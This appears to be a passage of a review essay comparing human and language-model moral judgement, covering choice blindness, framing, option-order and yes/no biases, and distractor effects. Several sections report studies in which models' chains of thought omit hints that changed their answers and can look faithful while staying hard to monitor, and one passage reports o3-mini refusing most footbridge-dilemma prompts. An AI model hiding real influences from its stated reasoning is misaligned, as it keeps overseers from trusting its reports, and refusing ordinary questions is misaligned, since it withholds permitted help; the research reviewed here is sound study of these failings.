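Choice blindness is the failure to notice that you received something other than what you chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants did not notice the swap at the time in 87% of the trials that included one. Some explained their choice by citing a feature found only on the face they had rejected. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*,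 Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) linked choice blindness to Nisbett and Wilson's article. They wrote that the article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no research programme was continuing its work.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg then tried the trick on moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some saw general principles, and others saw current issues such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

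The first page carried a lightly glued slip of paper with several of the statements printed on it. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new version of those statements underneath. Two of the statements now had the opposite meaning, but the participant's ratings did not change. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers asked participants to read out three of their answers, including the two reversed ones, and explain them.

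Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three independent raters, who did not know the original ratings, read the transcripts and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed the reversals more often, but participants still missed 31% of them when the original rating was at the very end of the scale.

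These reasons supported the opposite of the participants' original answers, so they cannot have caused those answers. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence that people can give sincere and coherent reasons that played no part in a choice. It did not measure how often people do this when nobody has tampered with their answers. Participants may also have seen merit in both sides of a hard question, in which case the trick brought out considerations they already accepted.

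Hall and colleagues think their results also pose a difficulty for Haidt. If moral verdicts come from strong gut feelings, a reversed statement should have felt wrong to the person reading it aloud, but often it didn't.

### Influences that models leave out

The early result for language models closely resembles the stocking study. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option "(A)". On the next question the models tended to choose "(A)" even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. Their chains of thought justified the answer on its merits and did not mention the pattern.

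In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested newer reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

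Comparing those rates with the stocking study, in which nobody mentioned position, is unfair to people. The hints were written into the question, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause that is plausible and easy to notice. A fairer test would give people the same hints and count how many admitted to using them, though some of them might hide it too.

Researchers can also find unfaithful explanations without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers, and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. The model has fitted at least one of those explanations to its answer. The paper reports that reasoning models were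 generally more faithful than others, though "still not entirely faithful".

By 2026, the results were more complicated, and no single rate summarized them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason. That work used only one multiple-choice exam and one type of hint, a suggested answer that the model might adopt to please the user. Other work in the review suggests that a model's private working may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same gap between a model's thinking and its stated answer. A model can also appear faithful in tests but be hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

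Both 2026 papers date from March, and developers have released newer models since. Faithfulness varies so much between models and tasks that the published rates are a poor guide to these newer models. Most of the tests also used questions with a correct answer, so they show that models omit influences on their answers, but show little about which influences models omit when they make moral judgements.

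### Moral reasons written before and after the choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a moral dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. In half of the test, the models had to give reasons before choosing, and in the other half they had to choose first. When a model chose first, the reasons it then wrote cannot have influenced its choice.

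Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, or based on outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, or based on duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. The difference was +0.05 when models reasoned first and +0.23 when they explained a choice already made, so the explanations given after the choice were more consequentialist. The +0.05 is close to an even split and slightly favours consequentialism, although Samway and colleagues describe chains of thought as favouring deontology.

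The models' choices also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far models favoured the larger group, the average was 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. This is good evidence that asking for reasoning beforehand affects verdicts. But the two sets of reasons are hard to compare because they often support different choices. A cleaner test would compare only cases in which a model made the same choice both times.

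Samway and colleagues also found that reasons written before the choice better predicted whether a model saved larger groups than reasons written afterwards. They think the earlier reasons are probably more faithful, but say they cannot establish causality. They are right to be careful, because a model that tends to favour larger groups may also tend to write about the number of lives at stake, even if the writing did not lead to the choice.

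Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. The reasoning models appealed more to outcomes on average, even though they reasoned before answering, so appeals to outcomes also should not be treated as a sign of rationalisation.

MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of this field, draws a harsher conclusion. More capable models appealed more to outcomes when the groups differed in size and more to duties when they were equal, which the overview treats as a sign of "context-sensitive rationalisation". But when the groups are equal, counting lives gives no reason to choose one over the other, so a thoughtful person would also look for some other consideration, and doing so would not be rationalising.

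### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* bases its hypothesis of moral ventriloquism partly on the finding that some models gave justifications at a high stage of Kohlberg's scale for choices at a lower stage. A stated principle that does not fit the choice is unlikely to have produced it. The argument therefore depends on how the researchers assigned the stages.

Three language models (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) scored the justifications, and their averages fell between 5.35 and 5.47 on the six-stage scale. No human checked the results. The models' agreement is only mildly reassuring because, as the paper acknowledges, their training may lead all three to reward lofty moral language.

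The scoring of choices is more doubtful. The paper's charts appear to count breaking a rule as the principled action and following one as the lower-stage action. A model that told a patient the truth out of respect for human dignity would then be scored as a mismatch, even though its reason fits its choice. The charts also show that the choices depended heavily on the dilemma. Almost all the models' choices broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and almost all followed it in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth.

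The human baseline has problems too, because the researchers tested no people. They compared the models with round "typical" percentages, including about 50% of people at Stage 4, and credited these to the Moral Machine experiment and the wider literature on moral development. The Moral Machine collected over 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, but choices alone cannot show the stage of anyone's reasons. The typical figures may still be roughly right.

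Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. One table classes 10% of the models' responses as Stage 4, but a chart shows Stage 4 responses from only two of the 13 models. They make up about 11% of each of those two models' responses, which would be under 2% overall.

The ventriloquism hypothesis is probably still partly right. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and people approve of talk about dignity and rights. But the paper also reports a fairly strong overall association between the stage of the reasons and the choice, and presents ventriloquism as an interpretation that would need evidence from inside the models to confirm. The hint experiments are better evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

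### Testing a reason by editing it

The parity argument answers this charge fairly well if the charge is only that models sometimes give reasons that did not produce their verdicts. People do this too, both when they make moral judgements and when they choose between products in shops. It is harder to say whether they do it to a similar degree, because none of these studies gave people and models the same task.

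Models and people also differ in what researchers can test. Because a chain of thought written before the answer can affect it, a researcher can stop the model, change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes a study of Claude models that made three such changes. The researchers cut the reasoning short to see whether the later steps mattered, inserted mistakes to see whether the answer followed them, and paraphrased the text to see whether the answer depended on the exact wording as well as the meaning. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

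Nobody can insert a mistake into a person's private thoughts and then rerun their thinking from that point. Psychologists can vary the scenario, as Cushman and colleagues did, or change what people believe they answered, as Hall and colleagues did. They can also supply an argument and limit the time for thinking about it. These methods mostly show what influences a group on average, and rarely show whether one person's stated reason led to a particular verdict.

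However, editing a model's written reasoning cannot always show whether that reasoning explains the verdict faithfully. Suppose a user mentions that she opposes euthanasia, and this leads a model to write three arguments against it and then condemn it. Deleting the arguments might well change the verdict, which would show that they had influenced it. The explanation would still be unfaithful because it left out the user's opinion, which prompted the arguments. A model might also settle on its answer before writing anything, based on the same considerations it then writes down. In that case, deleting the text would change nothing, even though the explanation was accurate.

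Even so, a chain of thought that passes several of these tests is better evidence of what produced a verdict than a person's word usually is. One that fails gives the critic direct evidence against a particular model, where against a particular person there would often be only suspicion. None of this helps a model that answers first and explains afterwards. Its explanation is much closer to an ordinary human report, and deserves similar caution. (Whether to demand better explanations from an algorithm than from an official is a separate question, about accountability.)

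### Whether rationalisation has its uses

Two theories treat people's habit of finding reasons after they reach a verdict as useful. If they are right, rationalisation may discredit human judgement less than it first seems to, and perhaps models can be defended in the same way.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) notes that habits, instincts and social norms produce much of what people do, without any weighing of costs and benefits. These influences can still contain useful information. When people rationalise, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour sensible, and may then adopt them. Their account of what caused the behaviour is false, but it can improve later reasoning.

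Suppose a man has never read his housemate's letters, only because he was brought up not to. When someone asks why, he says that people should control who knows about their private lives. This wasn't his reason before, but it may be a good principle. He can now apply it to his housemate's phone, which his upbringing didn't cover.

Cushman's defence of rationalisation works only when the original behaviour contained some wisdom to extract, and a preference for the rightmost stockings contains none. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people who fail to notice that their choice has been swapped may even come to like the option they had rejected. One commentator on Cushman's article accepted that rationalisation might sometimes make hidden intuitions available, but thought Cushman went too far in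 arguing that it is mostly right on average.

Some of this could apply to a language model. Training may give a model dispositions that reflect a good deal of human moral experience, and explaining a judgement could turn one of them into a principle that the model uses later in the same conversation. A conversation does not by itself alter the model, so the principle usually goes no further unless it is saved for later use or included in further training. If the disposition is a tendency to choose the option labelled "(A)", it contains no moral principle worth extracting.

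Cushman argues that rationalisations can be useful, but he concedes that they do not give the real reasons for a verdict. If a model relied on a rationalisation in a later case, it might reach the later verdict for a good reason, but its explanation of the first verdict would still be false.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) offer a more social defence. They argue that reasoning is mainly for producing arguments that convince others and for judging the arguments others make. People are biased and rather lazy when they argue for their own side, but more demanding when they listen to someone else. A group that disagrees can therefore reason better than its members do alone, because each side looks for weaknesses the other has missed. Hall and colleagues suggest that their participants, who heard no opposing arguments, had unknowingly persuaded themselves with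 their own.

This defence depends on having listeners who push back. A person who asks a chatbot for moral advice is often alone and may be hoping to hear that she was right. The people who rate a model's answers during training are also an audience, but they approve explanations they find convincing or agreeable, and usually cannot tell whether those explanations are faithful.

Users and developers can restore some of the missing disagreement. A user can ask for the strongest case against the verdict, or developers can have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Either method might lead to better verdicts, as argument sometimes does among people, but it would not reveal why the first model gave the verdict it did.

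## Verdicts that change with wording and order

The third charge is that a model's verdicts change with the wording. Researchers can test this by describing the same case in two ways and comparing the answers, without needing to know how anyone reached a verdict.

A comparison of this kind can reveal two errors: changing a verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed, and keeping it when something relevant has. Suppose Tomasz asks whether he may read his daughter's diary, then asks again but calls it her "journal". The verdict should stay the same. If he adds that she asked him to read it, the verdict should probably change, though he has added only a few words.

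A judge can err by changing a verdict without good reason or by keeping it when there is good reason to change it. Anyone can pass a test for only the first error by answering "wrong" to every case, or a test for only the second by changing the verdict whenever the wording changes. Most studies of people and models look only for the first error.

It isn't always obvious whether two descriptions state the same facts. *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* describes the best-known example, Kahneman and Tversky's "Asian disease problem". A disease will probably kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. In the first wording, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the second wording, 400 people will die under the certain programme, and the gamble has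 a one-in-three chance that nobody will die. People typically choose the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second, although the numbers are the same in both. A reader could object that "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400.

### What rewording does to people's verdicts

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) made a similar change to the trolley problem. Some students read that throwing the switch would result in the death of one person, and others read that it would save five. Both descriptions were accurate, but students favoured throwing the switch more when the wording mentioned saving. Wording accounted for almost a tenth of the variation in answers on the average question. *Moral judgment reloaded* presents a later set of dilemmas that guards against this effect by mentioning both killing and saving in each description and using neither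 word in the question.

McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments that described outcomes positively to some people and negatively to others. The wording moved moral judgements by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With an effect of 0.22, a random person given the positive wording would judge more favourably than a random person given the negative wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

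Knowledge of the subject does not seem to protect people from framing effects. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, an experiment about the Tulsa race massacre, found no overall effect of framing but found one among participants who already knew about the massacre.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared more than 300 philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of cases, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley and diverting the trolley with a switch, in different orders. People who judge the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly, perhaps because they want their two verdicts to match. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end. In a follow-up study (2015), Schwitzgebel and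 Cushman made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and the verdicts of philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no more stable than those of the others.

Demaree-Cotton (2016) reviewed the framing experiments and estimated that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes. However, most such experiments give each participant only one wording, so they provide limited evidence about individuals.

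### How many people change their verdict

Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under wording A, and 45% of another group approve of it under wording B. If the groups are large and people were assigned to them at random, each group would have answered like the other if it had read the other wording. The verdicts of at least 15% of people therefore depend on the wording, and the share could be higher.

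Each person belongs to one of four types:

- those who would approve under both wordings (*x*)
- those who would approve only under A (*a*)
- those who would approve only under B (*b*)
- those who would approve under neither (*y*)

The first group's result gives *x* + *a* = 60%, and the second group's gives *x* + *b* = 45%, so *a* − *b* = 15%. The share of people whose verdict changes with the wording is *a* + *b*, which equals 15% + 2*b*. That share therefore depends on *b*, the share who would approve only under the less popular wording.

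Since *b* cannot be less than zero, the verdicts of at least 15% of people depend on the wording. At that minimum, 45% always approve, 40% never do, and 15% approve only under A.

The upper bound requires *b* to be as large as possible. Everyone who approves only under B disapproves under A, and only 40% of people disapprove under A, so *b* cannot exceed 40%. The share of people whose verdict depends on the wording is then 15% + 2 × 40% = 95%, with 55% approving only under A, 40% only under B, 5% under both and 0% under neither.

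If two wordings of a question get approval rates *p* and *q*, the share of people whose answer depends on the wording lies between |*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease experiment, 72% of one group chose the certain programme when it was described as "saving" people, and 22% of another group chose it when the description said people would "die". The wording therefore determined the choice of between 50% and 94% of people.

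The upper bounds are hard to believe for most wordings, because they require large numbers of people to react in opposite directions. If everyone affected by the wording shifts the same way, the lower bound is exact. But a phrase such as "tough on crime" probably attracts some readers and repels others, and results from separate groups cannot show how many readers reacted each way. Where Demaree-Cotton's 80% rests on separate groups, it is the highest stability consistent with the data.

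Psychologists can give one person both wordings of a question, but the person may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Researchers can give a model each wording in a fresh session, with no memory of the other, and count the questions on which its verdict changes.

Researchers comparing a model's answers to two wordings have to take two precautions. The first is to submit the same wording twice as well, because a model's answers vary by chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with the Reddit posts, and their four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) gave inconsistent verdicts on between 4% and 13% of unedited posts. The second is to submit both wordings at about the same time, because a model's answers can also change over days. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked one fixed version of GPT-4o whether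 to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but could not confirm it.

### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people and models on the same dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas, as did GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models were more altruistic than the people on the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

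The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. In these, the models chose inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference "omission bias", and people have it too.

Omission bias is not clearly an error. The principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it would justify some of the bias, but not all, because the models preferred inaction even when acting broke no moral rule.

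The second study separated a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose a health minister could legalise a practice. You can ask "Should the minister legalise it?" or "Should the minister keep it illegal?" Someone who prefers inaction will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Someone who prefers the word "no" will answer "no" to both, which is contradictory advice.

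Cheung and colleagues put logically equivalent versions of their dilemmas to the models and to 474 new participants (490 in their preprint). The models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded, though the preprint names GPT-4o as an exception. People's answers changed a little with the wording but did not lean systematically towards "no".

The third study used everyday quarrels from "Am I the Asshole?" The models again showed both biases, and people showed neither. The fourth compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The biases did not appear in the version trained only to predict text, or in Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained as a chatbot showed both strongly. So the biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant, at least in this family of models. That makes it harder to defend them as habits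 picked up from human writing.

People do have biases of this general kind, such as a tendency to agree with survey statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect and tests for it in GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and two Llama models, using questions about legal texts. In English, the models moved towards "no" instead. All but one did so even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

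Many of Braun's questions had nothing to do with morality, such as whether a sentence was a definition. If models also lean towards "no" on questions like that, their doing so is little evidence of how they weigh moral considerations, though it still makes their moral advice unreliable.

### Newer models and the three parts of a "yes"

The models in those studies are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas and collected about 1.35 million answers. Huang points out that when a model answers "yes", it picks a word, picks an option in a certain position, and affirms what the question proposes. Any of these three choices could cause a bias.

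To separate them, Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, listing "yes" and "no" in both orders. Another test replaced these words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". The scores run from −1 to +1. In the yes/no test, a model that always said "no" would score −1, one that always said "yes" would score +1, and one that answered the two questions consistently would score 0.

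Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, so it almost always answered "no", although Huang could not decode all of its responses. Most of the score came from the word itself and the rest from its position. With neutral labels, the model showed no measurable bias toward rejecting what the question proposed, so its bias seems to have been against the word "yes" rather than against approving.

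GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. It scored −0.08 on ordinary yes/no questions, which looks like near-perfect consistency. With neutral labels it scored +0.42, meaning it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Both results can hold because a bias against the word "yes" can cancel a bias towards agreeing. Luna's lean is closer to the human tendency to agree with survey statements than to the lean towards "no", though Huang did not put these questions to people.

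Reasoning reduced bias in some models. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero and lowered Luna's lean towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 it almost removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but it was so decisive about these dilemmas that they could hardly have revealed larger ones. Huang found at least one bias in each of the 23 combinations of model and setting. Some of the smallest may be due to chance, because Huang did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

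When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, most of the trouble disappeared. Two classifying models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they never read the same answer as favouring opposite courses. The decisions also agreed well with the tested models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales. Apparently the tested models had fairly stable views on the dilemmas, and the yes/no format distorted those views. So when an answer flips, the judgement behind it may not have changed.

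Himmelreich found a different distortion in older OpenAI models. When the prompt only named the trolley problem, GPT-4o said "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" in 14% of runs, but it said "yes" in 99% when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what you should do. In a comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4o said "yes" every time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it. The 14% figure came mostly from refusals and evasive replies, so the model had usually given no verdict to change.

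The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered "yes" to pulling the lever in the trolley problem in at least 86% of runs under every wording. Their answers about pushing a man off a footbridge varied much more. When the prompt named the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini answered "yes" in 2% of runs and refused to answer in 86%. When the prompt described the dilemma instead, it answered "yes" in 71%.

### Options in a different order

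"Order effect" can refer to the order of cases or to the order of options within one question. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments with philosophers, participants judged one case and then another, and the first verdict affected the second. When a model changes its answer because two options in a single question have swapped places, there is no earlier verdict to be consistent with. The human finding is therefore only a loose parallel to the machine one. Survey researchers have found that the order of options can affect people too, but the experiments with philosophers do not measure that.

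Oh and Demberg studied the effect of option order by repeating Takemoto's earlier work, which gave language models the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In Takemoto's data, sparing pets appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as sparing humans did, so a model biased towards answering "Case 1" would appear to favour pets. Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, then changed the layout and counted how often each model's choice changed.

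| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the contents of the two cases | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Swapping only the labels | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Using "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Adding a double bar between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Chance probably accounts for some of these changes, but it cannot easily explain the Mistral column. Mistral usually changed its choice when the cases swapped places and rarely did when only the labels moved, which suggests that it was mostly choosing by position.

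Averages can hide this problem. One version of another model, OLMo, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time, so it would reverse its verdict almost every time the two cases were swapped. Because the cases were balanced, its average results suggested that it was indifferent to most features of the people involved.

### Retold stories and close cases

When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold a story from another point of view, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 17% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 23%, DeepSeek V3 in 27% and Qwen2.5 in 30%. Four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) were not clearly more consistent. They changed 19% of their verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions or changed how they asked for the verdict.

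Most of the instability was in ambiguous quarrels. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, while those that blamed only the other person changed 9% of the time. Huang's results fit this pattern, since the biases were largest where a model only slightly favoured one answer and disappeared where it strongly favoured one. Oh and Demberg also report that when a case contained no real conflict of values, models answered accurately regardless of the prompt's form.

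So wording seems to change verdicts mainly when the arguments are evenly balanced. This is a partial defence of the models, since a small push is enough to sway a judge in such cases, and psychologists also tend to choose dilemmas on which people are divided. But the cases people take to an adviser are often close, and someone who receives only a "yes" or "no" cannot tell that a different phrasing would have produced the opposite answer.

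### Edits that should change the verdict

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the second error. They changed a few words, or even one letter, in each of 30 short descriptions of behaviour so that the meaning changed greatly. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

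| Behaviour, with the edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" → "into" a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

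The edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. On the original descriptions, the models' ratings had matched people's almost perfectly, so a researcher who tested only those descriptions would have concluded that the models judge much as people do.

People missed some of the changes too. On average they still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, perhaps because they misread the sentence or assumed he wanted to go there. Some edited items were also strange, such as offering to help a neighbour paint his dog, and it isn't clear what the right rating would be. But the items about the prisoners and the beard are straightforward, and GPT-4o-mini got both wrong.

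This failing may be smaller in newer models. The three models tested in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* changed their choices mainly when a rewording reversed the values in a case, as a model that avoids both errors would. However, those rewordings were about what patients wanted, which is harder to miss than a single changed letter.

Models are harder to assess when people disagree about whether a change matters. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added context to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. One kind of added context changed strangers, such as the hostages, into members of "your family". Another stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater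 loss of life.

Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version raised people's willingness by about 12 points and the spelled-out benefit by about 8. The models, on average, responded most to the spelled-out benefit, which mostly repeats what a reader could already work out, whereas the family version changes a fact about the case. The human sample was small, so the difference between 12 and 8 points might not appear in a larger one. Still, the results suggest that people and models can be equally sensitive to context overall and respond to different things. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not reliably shift as people did when the context changed.

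### What people share with the models

The parity argument holds only if people show the failing to a comparable degree. People come fairly close to the models in preferring inaction. Both showed this preference in the serious dilemmas, although it was stronger in the models, and people did not show it in the everyday quarrels. People, including philosophers, also change their verdicts when a description mentions deaths instead of lives saved. Critics therefore cannot treat sensitivity to wording in general as a sign that only machines reason badly.

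The form of a question affects models more than people. Cheung and colleagues found that people's answers changed only slightly between logically equivalent questions, while models' answers often reversed. The older models in Schröder and colleagues' study were also much worse than people at noticing edits that changed the meaning.

Some models systematically lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, and people do not appear to. Changing a verdict because "Case 1" has become "(A)" may also be peculiar to models. Oh and Demberg cite work in which typing errors changed models' survey answers, although people are known to be robust to them. But none of these studies gave people the relabelled car dilemmas, so that difference seems likely but was not measured.

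The effects found only in models are the hardest to excuse by comparison with people. They may also be the weakest evidence about moral reasoning, because models lean towards "no" on questions about legal definitions too, and much of the instability in Huang's tests disappeared when the models could answer in a sentence.

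## Verdicts moved by mood and irrelevant detail

The fourth charge against language models is that distractors, details with no moral bearing on a case, shift their judgements. A woman deciding whether her brother should repay a loan, for example, ought to reach the same answer whether or not the room smells of drains. Defenders could cite the many published psychology experiments in which a bad smell or a bitter drink made people's moral judgements harsher, but that research has held up much less well than the research on framing effects.

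### Disgust and harsher verdicts

Psychologists call disgust incidental when its cause has nothing to do with the act being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised participants to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly in stories that contained their word. Some even found fault with a student council member who picked discussion topics that would interest both students and professors. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) reported harsher judgements from people who smelled something foul, worked in a dirty room, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) got a similar result with a bitter drink.

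These results were consistent with Haidt's view that intuition drives moral judgement. If an unrelated smell changes a verdict, the verdict cannot depend only on reasons drawn from the case.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgement task. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which means a random person from the disgust group would judge more harshly than a random person from the control group only about 53% of the time.

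Even that figure is probably too high, because journals prefer to publish striking results. Landy and Goodwin found some signs of this bias, and when they corrected for it the effect disappeared (−0.01). They also treated 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments may have changed more than disgust. A foul smell, for example, can also irritate people.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied that the review had confirmed most of their findings but drawn the wrong conclusions. In three of their four experiments, the effect had depended on how closely people attend to their own bodily sensations, and averaging over everyone could hide an effect that only some people show. That is possible, but it would mean that a bad smell hardly affects most people's verdicts, which does little to support the claim that people are as easily swayed as models.

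The pooled effect was largest for tastes and smells, so a bitter drink should have been one of the better ways to detect it. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the drink experiment at several sites, with 1,137 people in 11 samples, compared with 57 in the original. The overall effect was smaller than in the original and statistically indistinguishable from zero. One analysis found harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after a neutral one, but not harsher than after a sweet one, a pattern that disgust cannot easily explain.

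Other moods may affect moral judgement even if disgust does not. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) reported that people who had just watched a comedy clip were more likely to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. But this was one small experiment, like the early disgust studies, so its result may not hold up either.

### Smells, noise and helpfulness

Some of the best-known findings in this area are about conduct, not judgement. Mathews and Canon (1975) found that people were less likely to help a stranger when a lawnmower was running nearby. Baron (1997) found that shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells, such as baking. Situationist philosophers use such findings to argue that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does.

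Someone who doesn't stop to help a man pick up his dropped books may still agree that she should have. The noise may have made her hurry or kept her from noticing him. Experiments on helping measure what people do, so they cannot show that people's verdicts are unstable. The failure of the disgust experiments does not discredit the helping experiments either, which need their own replications.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) started from situationism in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which tested language models but no people. Their account of the human evidence is loose. They cite the lawnmower and cinnamon roll studies as evidence that moral judgements are unstable, but do not cite Landy and Goodwin's review. They also say that one set of their results mirrors a finding by Smith and colleagues (2011) that exposure to disgusting stimuli lowers approval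 of gay marriage. Smith and colleagues measured how strongly people's bodies reacted to disgusting images and found that people who reacted strongly were more likely to oppose gay marriage, which does not show that exposure changed anyone's view.

### Sixty distractors

Shaw and colleagues selected 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant text, "you" make breakfast and settle down with the newspaper. In a neutral one, "you" brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs "your" sleeve at a railway station. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse a person from ordinary duties.

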